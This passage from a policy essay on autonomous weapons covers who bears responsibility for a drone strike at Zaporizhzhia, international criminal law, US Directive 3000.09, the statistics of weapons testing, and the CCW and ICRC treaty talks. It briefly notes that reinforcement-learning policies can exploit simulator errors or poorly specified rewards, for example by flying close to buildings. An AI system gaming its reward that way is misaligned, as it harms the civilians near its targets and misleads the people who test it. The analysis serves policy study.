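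Sparrow's defense of the commander does not work here, because the order determined the city, the gas station and the approximate time of the strike. It left only the last part of the flight to the software.

The launching crew, or whoever planned the mission, entered the gas station as the destination. They may have understood very little about the software, but they did not need to understand it to know where they were sending an explosive. Without a radio link, they could not control the drone after launch, even to call it off if a bus pulled in to refuel. They presumably knew this, since a drone with no antenna is easy to recognize.

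It is unclear how closely any crew thinks about a single launch. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, or roughly three an hour, day and night.

International law attributes the conduct of a country's armed forces to the country, even if nobody has identified the programmer or officer involved. If the strike was unlawful, Russia is responsible for it and owes reparation.

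There is thus not much of a responsibility gap at Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) disagrees in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, arguing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, but it is also true of most bombing. An artillery crew that shells a gas station does not select its victims either, and people can usually say who killed them.

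The argument would be much stronger if the facts were slightly different. Suppose the crew had released the drone over the city to look for any propane tank, and it had found one behind a school kitchen. No human would have chosen the school. The crew would still be responsible for releasing such a weapon over a city, but that is a more general fault than attacking a school. The less a crew controls where and when a weapon attacks, the more often the crew will be to blame for releasing the weapon rather than for attacking a particular target.

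### If the drone had learned from reward

Suppose the strike was the same except that the developers had trained the steering by reinforcement learning in a simulator and frozen the policy before use. Their reward function gives 10 points for hitting a tank and subtracts 0.1 points for every second of flight, to encourage quick attacks.

A building stands between the drone and the tank. Cutting close past it takes 20 seconds and ends in the wall 3% of the time. Going the long way around takes 24 seconds and is safe. If a crash takes about as long as a hit, the two routes score

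cutting close: 0.97 × 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 7.7

going around: 10 − 24 × 0.1 = 7.6

The policy therefore learns to fly close to buildings, because the formula scores a crash into an occupied building no worse than a miss. The developers did not specify this behavior and may be surprised when they see it. If hitting a building carried a separate penalty of 4 points, flying close would score 7.58 and the policy would go around.

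Whoever wrote that reward function is responsible for this omission and for the rate at which the formula trades danger for speed. This responsibility is considerable, since it covers everything the policy does because of those numbers, on every flight. But the author isn't necessarily responsible for the three deaths in the same way as someone who intended them. How much blame the author deserves depends on what the author knew. An author who saw the 3% crash rate and accepted it took a risk with other people's lives, while one who never measured it was negligent. If the policy passed thorough tests and then crashed because of a reflection in a window that no reasonable test would have included, the author may not be to blame at all.

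The reward function also doesn't determine where the army uses the weapon. The same policy would endanger few civilians over an empty training range. If the developers told the army about the 3% and the army used the drone in a city anyway, most of the blame moves to the army. Sparrow makes this point about programmers who disclose a limitation, and it seems right. But it excuses only the developers, because the same disclosure warns the commander of the risk.

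Someone would therefore still be responsible if the system were trained with reinforcement learning. In one respect, responsibility would be easier to assign, because a reward function is a written record of what the developers wanted and how much they wanted it. The record is less clear if the reward was learned, for instance from the preferences of hundreds of raters.

The bigger difficulty would be evidence. The Ukrainian investigators could learn what the Molniya was looking for because the recognition software has to carry its categories on board. A frozen policy runs without its reward function, so developers have no reason to load that function onto the drone. Investigators would recover the network's weights and could test how it behaves, but many different reward functions can produce the same behavior. To find out whether somebody had left out a penalty for hitting buildings, they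 would need the developers' files, which would be in Russia.

### The problem of intent

A person can be morally to blame for carelessness, but the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes, usually requires more for a conviction. Article 30 of its statute says that, unless the statute provides otherwise, a person is guilty only if they acted with "intent and knowledge". For a consequence such as a death, intent means that the person wanted to cause it or was aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeals judges ruled in 2014 that the second option requires virtual certainty, so knowing that a death might well happen is not enough.

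This rule is very lenient toward the reward author. Someone who knows that the drone hits a building on 3% of its flights does not want the crashes and is far from certain that any particular flight will end in one. The same is true of a commander who has read the test results. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that a commander whose system kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it is unlikely to be prosecuted. That is probably right, since even many foreseeable deaths would not lead to a conviction under the court's reading of Article 30.

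The numbers look different for a whole campaign. If 2% of launches hit an occupied building, 100 launches hit at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

For 2,200 launches, the expected number of hits on occupied buildings is 44, and the chance of none is negligible. A commander who knows the rate and orders that many launches is virtually certain that some will hit occupied buildings, though no one can say which launches will. It is not settled whether judges would consider the campaign as a whole or each launch separately. There is a good moral case for considering the whole campaign, since otherwise a commander could make any number of deaths count as unintended by splitting them into enough small risks.

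Even so, intent may be a smaller obstacle at Zaporizhzhia than it seems, because the statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. The prosecutor has to show that the accused meant to attack the gas station and knew it was civilian, but not that they meant to kill anyone. The drone's software does not affect whether somebody sent it there on purpose. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military figures over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, and the charges included this crime.

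If the gas station was fueling army trucks, it could have been a lawful target rather than a civilian object. The prosecutor would then have to rely on a different crime, that of launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. For that crime, the crash rate, the missing link to an operator and Article 30 would all matter a great deal. Recruitment centers, which Russia also targeted with these drones, are much closer to ordinary military targets, so a crash on the way to one would better illustrate the problem that Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes.

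### Blame for taking a risk

The most natural reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for running a risk even when they cannot control how it turns out. Criminal law in many countries already works this way. A builder who ignores a cracked beam may be guilty of manslaughter if it collapses and kills someone, even though he didn't want anyone to die.

This covers most realistic cases of harm by a learned weapon, because developers can know that a weapon is unpredictable. A team that cannot say how its policy behaves near buildings knows that it cannot when it decides to send the weapon into a city. The ICRC goes further and calls for a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. The reply does not cover harm that occurs even though everyone has taken proper care, and it is of little use to prosecutors at the International Criminal Court unless the court's member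 states add a crime of recklessness to its statute. Adding one would probably be the most useful change to criminal law here.

### Command responsibility

Military law also holds commanders responsible for crimes they failed to prevent. Article 28 of the court's statute applies to commanders who knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take reasonable measures to stop the crimes or have them punished. "Should have known" is a far lower standard than virtual certainty, so the rule looks like a way around Article 30.

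Command responsibility is less useful than it looks because it requires that a person under the commander's control committed a crime, and a drone is not a person. If the launching crew knew they were attacking a civilian gas station, the officers above them could be liable for failing to stop the attack. If the crew reasonably believed the target was lawful and the drone then hit a house, there is no underlying crime, so the rule does not apply.

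Lawmakers could extend command responsibility to machines, making an officer liable for failing to restrain a weapon that he or she should have known was dangerous. Part of the existing rule would carry over well, since an officer can ground a type of drone after a bad crash, but the duty to punish offenders would not. Without a guilty subordinate, the new offense would amount to negligent use of a weapon, and it might be simpler to call it that.

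### Accepting responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), suggested that a person of sufficiently high rank could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This imputed accountability would rest on the agreement, whether or not the person could have prevented the harm. Sparrow had objected that simply assigning blame to an officer would be unfair, but it is less unfair if the officer volunteered.

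Similarly, government ministers sometimes resign over failures in their departments that they knew nothing about. The arrangement would give at least one powerful person a strong reason to ask about crash rates before signing, and a weapon that no general would sign for probably shouldn't be used.

But the penalty would have to be something like dismissal or loss of rank, because a decent criminal court does not imprison people for what others did merely because they offered to take responsibility. The army might also make a captain sign who could not realistically refuse. And an army that tests drones on gas stations is unlikely to adopt the system.

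### Making the state pay

In *War Torts* (2016), law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should have to compensate victims of serious violations by autonomous weapons, even if no individual is proven to be at fault. States already owe reparation for violations by their forces. But some violations are defined partly by what a person intended or knew, so a death may not count as a violation if no one had the required intent or knowledge.

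A stricter rule could cover accidents too. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation without having to identify who was at fault, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would spare the families of the Zaporizhzhia victims from having to prove how the drone's software worked, which only Russia can document.

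Liability would also put the cost on the party best able to reduce the danger. A state that must pay a fixed sum for each civilian death has a reason to pay for better steering. But it might decide that the sum is worth paying, just as the dogfighting agent could gain by accepting its altitude penalty, so liability cannot replace a prohibition on attacking civilians.

The greater weakness is enforcement. Russia does not recognize any duty to compensate Ukraine for the war. The Council of Europe set up a register in 2023 to record claims for damage caused by the invasion, but the register does not pay them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable as well as states. Courts can reach an established manufacturer more easily than a foreign army, so this might work for Western arms companies, but it would do little against freelancers in Russia.

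### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders control whether autonomous weapons cause harm because they decide whether to deploy them, even if they cannot control exactly how the weapons act. In a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, similarly concluded that under existing law, the people who decide to use such a system remain accountable for that decision.

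By contrast, *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, compares weapons to bridges. Engineers build bridges to withstand a certain load, and regulators accept a small chance that one will fail. If a well-designed and well-maintained bridge collapses in a freak storm, there may be nobody to blame, and this is no reason to stop building bridges. Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of weapons, if the tolerated failure rate is low enough and the weapon distributes the risks of war fairly.

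Himmelreich's view fits Zaporizhzhia well, because the commander and the crew could have prevented the deaths by not launching. It is less persuasive when a weapon has so much freedom that the decision to deploy it does little to determine whom it will attack, as with the drone sent to look for tanks anywhere in a city. If that drone attacked a school, the commander could be plainly responsible for deploying it, but it could still be unclear whether anyone was as fully responsible for the attack as a pilot would be.

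The comparison with bridges has a different problem. People who cross a bridge benefit from it, and a public authority sets the tolerated failure rate on their behalf. The people of Zaporizhzhia got nothing from the Molniya, and the army attacking them decided how often the drone could fail. Simpson and Müller answer that the public must regulate the design of such weapons. That would require somebody to set a failure rate, test each weapon against it, and have the power to block the use of any weapon that fails the test.

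## The US rule on testing weapons that learn

The US Defense Department has taken on part of the job that Simpson and Müller give to public regulators, through Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current public text, the department's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing and senior approval but specifies no failure rate. It does not distinguish reinforcement learning from other training methods, and the public does not know whether developers used reinforcement learning for any weapon reviewed under it.

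### Human judgment and senior review

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it does not define. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who writes that the phrase does not mean manual control. A person may study the area and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Many people who call for meaningful human control want more than that.

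Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials must verify, for example, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request operator input.

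Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, do not need this review. The definition allows their software to decide when to fire, so a learned policy could fly a dogfight and decide when to shoot without senior review, provided a person had picked the opposing aircraft. It would still need testing and a legal review. An American copy of the Zaporizhzhia drone would count as autonomous, because a type of target, such as propane tanks, is not a "specific target group" under the directive.

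Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases by shooting at incoming objects. It is less clear whether the rule covers targeting software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

The review may have had little practical effect so far. In 2019 the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The same article describes the 2023 revision as clarifying the procedure without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) credited the Pentagon with taking the process seriously but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

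The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing, so on paper even an urgent weapon must be tested. Basumallik and colleagues explain that Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, in unclassified form and with reasons.

### Is the 2023 text still in force?

The last published version of the directive is probably still in force. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. A commentary in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI mandate*, noted the deadline in the week it fell. No new version seems to have been public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing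 it.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" schedule, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A looser directive could also loosen the limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract.

Congress may take some of these decisions away from the Pentagon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft Senate defense bill that would write the review process into law, add criteria for testing and create a repository for failures and near misses. The bill would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Such records would have helped the investigators in Zaporizhzhia. The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

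### The duty to review new weapons

International law has an older rule. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. More than 170 states belong to the treaty, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and Sweden, but the United States, Israel, India and Iran do not. The ICRC thinks even states outside the treaty must review their new weapons, but lawyers disagree about this.

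The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires a preliminary legal review before development, another before fielding, and a review of any intended modification. Russia is bound by Article 36, so it had to review the software that let the Molniya choose a target. Nothing public shows whether it did. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them.

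Lawyers can examine an artillery shell once, because the officer who fires it chooses the target. In an autonomous weapon, the software makes that choice, so lawyers also have to examine how it chooses. If the software keeps learning in use, it will no longer follow the policy the lawyers approved.

After a weapon's initial operational testing, the directive requires appropriate testing of "any further changes". It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved.

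Neither threshold fits weapons that learn during use very well. A Q-learning system keeps the same update formula while its estimates, and so its actions, change. If "algorithm" means the formula, it never changes, but if it means the policy, every update changes it and the weapon would have to stop for testing each time. The second reading makes more sense for safety, since the policy determines whom the weapon attacks. But it would effectively ban continuous learning in combat, and the directive does not state such a ban.

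Small changes also add up. If each update alters the weapon's decision in one situation out of a thousand, no single update looks substantial, but 300 of them could alter 30% of its decisions. The directive sensibly compares the modified weapon with the version that officials approved rather than with the previous version, but it gives no method for measuring the difference.

### What clean trials prove

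Suppose a weapon fails in each trial with the same probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. If the true failure rate were above this bound, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%.

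| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The X-62A team made 21 test flights while rewriting the jet's software. If every flight had used the same version and none had failed, the record would show only that the failure rate was below about 13%. If the team changed the software before every flight, the last version flew only once, and one flight without a failure would rule out almost no failure rates.

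Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent never lost by flying too low in 300 simulated fights, so its true rate of such losses was probably below 1%. The version without an altitude penalty lost this way three times. This is weak evidence that the penalty helped, because even if it made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance that all three losses came from that version.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 failure-free trials of one unchanged version. At ten live trials a day, that takes more than eight years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. The computer has to stay the same too, since Lockheed Martin's engineers found that a different graphics chip could change who won.

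After each update, testers have to start counting trials again unless engineers can show that the old results still apply. Engineers may be able to show this if they have replaced only a radio, but it is much harder after they have retrained a neural network, because a small change in its parameters can alter its behavior in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for each weekly version of Centaur before the next one arrived, testers would have to complete a trial every 20 seconds, day and night.

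The calculation also favors the weapon, because thirty thousand attacks on the same truck in the same weather are hardly independent trials, and an enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails.

How low the rate should be is a separate decision. The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The people near a target have no part in deciding what is acceptable, and without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon has met them.

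### What simulation can add

A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight. It can test situations that would be too dangerous to stage, such as an airliner crossing between two fighters. It can also repeat the same situation with the old and new versions of the weapon. Testers can use reinforcement learning to train an opponent, rewarding it for making the weapon fail, which should find faults faster than random trials.

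These results apply to the real world only as far as the simulator resembles it. In the worst case, the weapon always fails when it meets something the simulator leaves out. Then

real failure rate ≤ failure rate in the simulator + share of real missions the simulator does not cover

Suppose 30,000 simulated runs without a failure show that the first term is below 0.01%, but one real mission in a hundred involves something nobody modeled, such as a new kind of jamming or the glare from a wet road. The bound on the real failure rate is then about 1%, and another million simulated runs would barely change it. If the weapon failed in only a tenth of the missions with unmodeled conditions, the bound would be about 0.11%, eleven times the bound from simulation alone.

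Only real missions can show how large the uncovered share is. If 21 flights all stay within the simulated conditions, testers can conclude only that the share is below about 13%, the same weak result as before. Simulation cannot replace live trials, but it can make each one more informative, because testers can check whether the real aircraft did what the simulator predicted.

A reinforcement learning agent may also learn to exploit errors in the simulator it trains in, so the trained policy may rely on situations that the simulator gets wrong. Testing the policy in a simulator built by a different team helps. Saab did something like this when it tested Helsing's agent in its own Gripen simulator.

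### The military case for adapting quickly

Armed forces reply that a weapon that cannot adapt soon fails, because the enemy changes its jamming, moves its radars or covers its vehicles, and a policy trained last month stops working. Basumallik and colleagues report that Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote in January 2026 that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In September he announced a new command for autonomous warfare, meant to address an acquisition system that has fallen behind the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

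Even someone who cares only about safety has reason to take the argument seriously. If the enemy starts painting ambulance markings on its trucks, a frozen policy's old failure rate no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed. The directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behavior. Slow retesting could delay those corrections and keep a weapon with a dangerous fault in service.

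Suppose jamming cuts a drone's hit rate from 80% to 20%, and an update would restore it to 70%. A unit that launches 50 drones a day and waits ten days for tests gives up about 250 hits. But if the update also raises the rate of attacks on the wrong target from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, using it untested for those ten days would cause about 25 such attacks. Sixty trials with no such attack would be enough to rule out a rate that high. Testers can therefore exclude the worst deterioration within days, without first running 30,000 trials, then limit where the unit may use the update and keep testing for rarer faults.

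Engineers can retrain the policy in batches at a base, so the weapon does not need to change itself. Learning inside the weapon saves the time needed to send data back and install an update, and is most useful when the radio link is lost. But a weapon that learns from combat learns partly from what the enemy shows it. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. For example, an enemy could park decoys beside a hospital until the drones learned to favor that area. The June memorandum requires the government to make sure no adversary can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It is hard to see how a weapon with open-ended learning in use could meet that requirement.

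A more effective weapon is not always good for everyone else, either. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war. A clean test record doesn't answer that objection, and a more reliable weapon might strengthen it.

### Three remedies for learning in use

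Simmons-Edler, Badman, Rajan and others argued in a 2025 paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, that rules should depend on how AI models behave. They proposed a separate definition for weapons whose modern AI creates new risks, such as unreliability in unfamiliar surroundings, and wanted AI researchers involved throughout making and enforcing the rules. This approach seems right for weapons that learn, because "autonomous" covers both a missile defense with fixed rules and a drone whose policy changes every night.

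The simplest rule would ban weapons from learning while in use, which would also stop them from exploring in combat. An army could check its own compliance by comparing digital fingerprints of the policy from before and after each mission. Foreign inspectors would find this much harder, which would make a treaty difficult to verify. The ban has little downside where engineers can send updates often, but it does not make those updates safe.

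Freezing and retesting each version deals with the updates but requires many trials. Engineers can reduce that number by running the approved policy and the new one on the same 30,000 recorded situations. If the decisions never differ, the policies probably disagree in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations of that kind, and the new version's failure rate can exceed the old one's by no more than that. This takes much less work than judging 30,000 outcomes. It works only for small changes, though, and an update made because the old version had stopped working is supposed to change its decisions. Comparing one step at a time can also miss small differences that build up over a flight.

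The third remedy lets the weapon change within bounds that testers have already covered. A drone might adjust three steering settings for wind, each with ten possible values. Testers could feasibly run 300 simulated trials of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 300,000 runs in total. They could not test every combination for a network with a million adjustable parameters. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar approach for medical software, which lets manufacturers get advance approval for a plan that lists which changes they will make and how they will test them.

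A separate safety layer that the learning cannot alter, like the one on the X-62A, can also set bounds. However, such a layer can limit where a weapon attacks much more easily than whom it attacks.

The best combination of these remedies probably treats the parts of a weapon differently. Steering could adapt within tested bounds, while the target-selection software stays frozen until a new version has passed its tests. An update that changes which people or objects the weapon will attack should also go back to the lawyers and senior officials, even if it changes only a few lines of code.

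The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

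## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive applies only to American forces. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss rules for all countries under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. Its members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had fielded them widely, and many governments hoped to act equally early on autonomous weapons.

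On November 21, 2026, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding, so it could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The members define these weapons by what they can do, so any rules would apply whether or not developers used reinforcement learning.

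### Who wants a treaty

The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Before the November meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. More than 70 states had accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

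Russia opposes new restrictions. Its delegate said in September that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that these weapons could reduce civilian harm in war. Russia accepts that humans must keep control but wants each state to decide how. The speech is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

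The United States also starts from existing law and holds that people cannot delegate their responsibility for obeying it to machines, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. At the September meeting, the U.S. delegate asked for more years of expert work and a voluntary exchange of national practices. By November, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

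The American and Russian position is stronger than its critics usually admit, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. But those laws do not specify how well a commander must understand a learned policy before relying on it. Austria warned in September that without common rules, each country will answer such questions in its own way.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997 after the CCW produced only restrictions. The resulting treaty was much stronger, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. South Africa, South Korea and India argued in September against splitting the autonomous weapons talks this way.

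### The experts' report

The convention's expert group (GGE on LAWS) adopted its report on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report's definition of autonomous weapons builds on the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that covered weapons able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the definition covers a weapon if the people planning the attack give it only a category of targets and it chooses within that category. He said it does not apply if they have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

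As under the Pentagon's directive, the Zaporizhzhia drone would probably count as an autonomous weapon, but a learned policy used against one aircraft that a person had picked would not.

The report requires "control and human judgment" so that attacks comply with the law. According to In den Bosch's summary, before a weapon is used, people must be able to understand how it will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The requirement during use is looser. Italy's delegate described control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", and Turkey stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control. A commander who limits the weapon's area and duration of operation in advance and then loses contact with it could probably claim to have complied.

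States disagreed even about the order of the words. Portugal and Pakistan wanted "human judgment and control", because "control and human judgment" might allow the machine to do the controlling. The concern has some basis, since engineers use "control" for what an autopilot does.

Earlier drafts were stricter about control during use. As Human Rights Watch (2026) described the version on the table that week, it called for a responsible chain of command and an ability to deactivate the weapon, as well as limits on such things as targets, time and area. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compared the final report with a draft from June. Delegations had removed several clauses that would have mattered for weapons that learn:

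| Clause in the June draft | Likely effect on a weapon that learns |
|---|---|
| The weapon may not substantially change its targets or mission limits without human approval | It could not learn in the field to attack a new type of target |
| States must review changes that affect how a weapon identifies or attacks targets | Lawyers would have to examine a retrained policy |
| States must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon works | Developers would need test results and records of its decisions |
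| The number of attacks it may make on its own is limited | A faulty policy could do only limited damage before a person stepped in |

The limit on attacks was probably the easiest of these to apply, because it works even if nobody understands the policy. A policy that picks the wrong target 2% of the time will make one wrong attack on average in 50 attacks. If it is allowed to attack only once, it can't make more than one wrong attack.

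No public account of the final report describes a clause on learning or adaptive systems, although delegates had discussed systems that learn. Turkey argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for them. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but that such weapons still had to be predictable. France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons as unresolved, and France also listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters.

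The June draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Israel objected that the law requires only that commanders make a reasonable estimate of harm from the information they have before an attack. The United States called the clause redundant. Austria could not understand the objections, since the clause had long been in the text unchallenged. Israel's account of the law is fair, but a commander who has no idea how a policy behaves in a city has no basis for a reasonable estimate. Without the clause, it is easier to argue that a vague estimate is enough.

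### What the ICRC would prohibit

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others within limits on targets, area, duration and scale.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, asks governments to keep the clause on anticipated effects and add one on people. The new clause would prohibit developing or using weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Under the clause, an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank and kill its crew, because its target would be the tank.

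The main reason is that soldiers can stop being lawful targets within seconds, by surrendering or being wounded, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine would reliably detect this. It also expects such weapons to spread to armed groups and to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort. Governments did not add the clause, and on December 3 the ICRC renewed its call in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

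Another proposal in the working paper would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying commuters again by the time the weapon arrives. This rule would have covered the Zaporizhzhia strike better than the ban on targeting people, because the drone was apparently searching for propane tanks. Using the quadcopters near Bakhmut, which were sent to destroy everything they encountered, would have broken both rules.

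A policy trained by reinforcement learning would make the ban on targeting people harder to verify, because its target profile may not be written down anywhere. If developers reward a policy for destroying army trucks, and those trucks usually have soldiers beside them in the simulator, the policy may learn to look for the soldiers. Inspectors could test for this by showing it the same trucks with and without people. If it attacked 90% of the trucks when people were nearby and 30% when they were not, the presence of people would be helping to trigger attacks, whatever the developers had intended.

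### Which learned weapons are unpredictable?

How much the ban would cover depends partly on what "explained" means in the ICRC's proposal. If someone must be able to give the reasons for each decision, the ban would extend well beyond reinforcement learning to almost all large neural networks, including ordinary target-recognition software trained on labeled images. It seems more sensible to require that the people using the weapon can explain what it does, when it fails and how much damage a failure could cause.

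By that standard, a frozen policy could be legal in one place and illegal in another. If engineers tested it thoroughly against warships in open water, a navy could predict its effects there well enough. But its effects in a crowded harbor would be unpredictable if nobody had tested it around ferries. The ICRC's wording allows for this, because it covers how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed.

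The ban would cover most weapons that keep learning during use, because tests of the original policy no longer show what effects to expect. It should exempt steering settings that vary only within a tested range.

Swarms of coordinating drones are the hardest case. Even if each drone runs a frozen policy that testers know well, the group may behave in ways that no test of a single drone would reveal. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the walls, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed.

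Coordination can also make a swarm's effects less predictable without changing the average. Suppose each of 20 drones has a 10% chance of attacking a building, so two attack on average. If the drones decide independently, the chance that ten or more attack is about 7 in a million. If the other 19 always copy the first drone, there is a 10% chance that all 20 attack. An officer who has tested the drones only one at a time would expect about two to attack and could end up destroying the whole block.

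The ban should therefore cover a swarm unless engineers have tested it as a group, at the size the army will use and in the kind of place where it will operate. A limit on the total number of attacks would also help.

### Meaningful human control

Most states that want a treaty want it to preserve "meaningful human control". The British advocacy group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that hardly anyone accepts a machine using force with no human control, but that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them isn't really in control either. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out such nominal control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Article 36 regards the phrase as an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific rules. American officials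 prefer "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of the Pentagon's directive.

The most influential philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They propose two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and likely effects, and who knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

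Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, so a well-designed system with no operator could in principle satisfy both. Some supporters of a ban will find that too permissive. But the account does explain what is wrong with merely formal approval, since an officer who approves a target every few seconds may satisfy neither condition.

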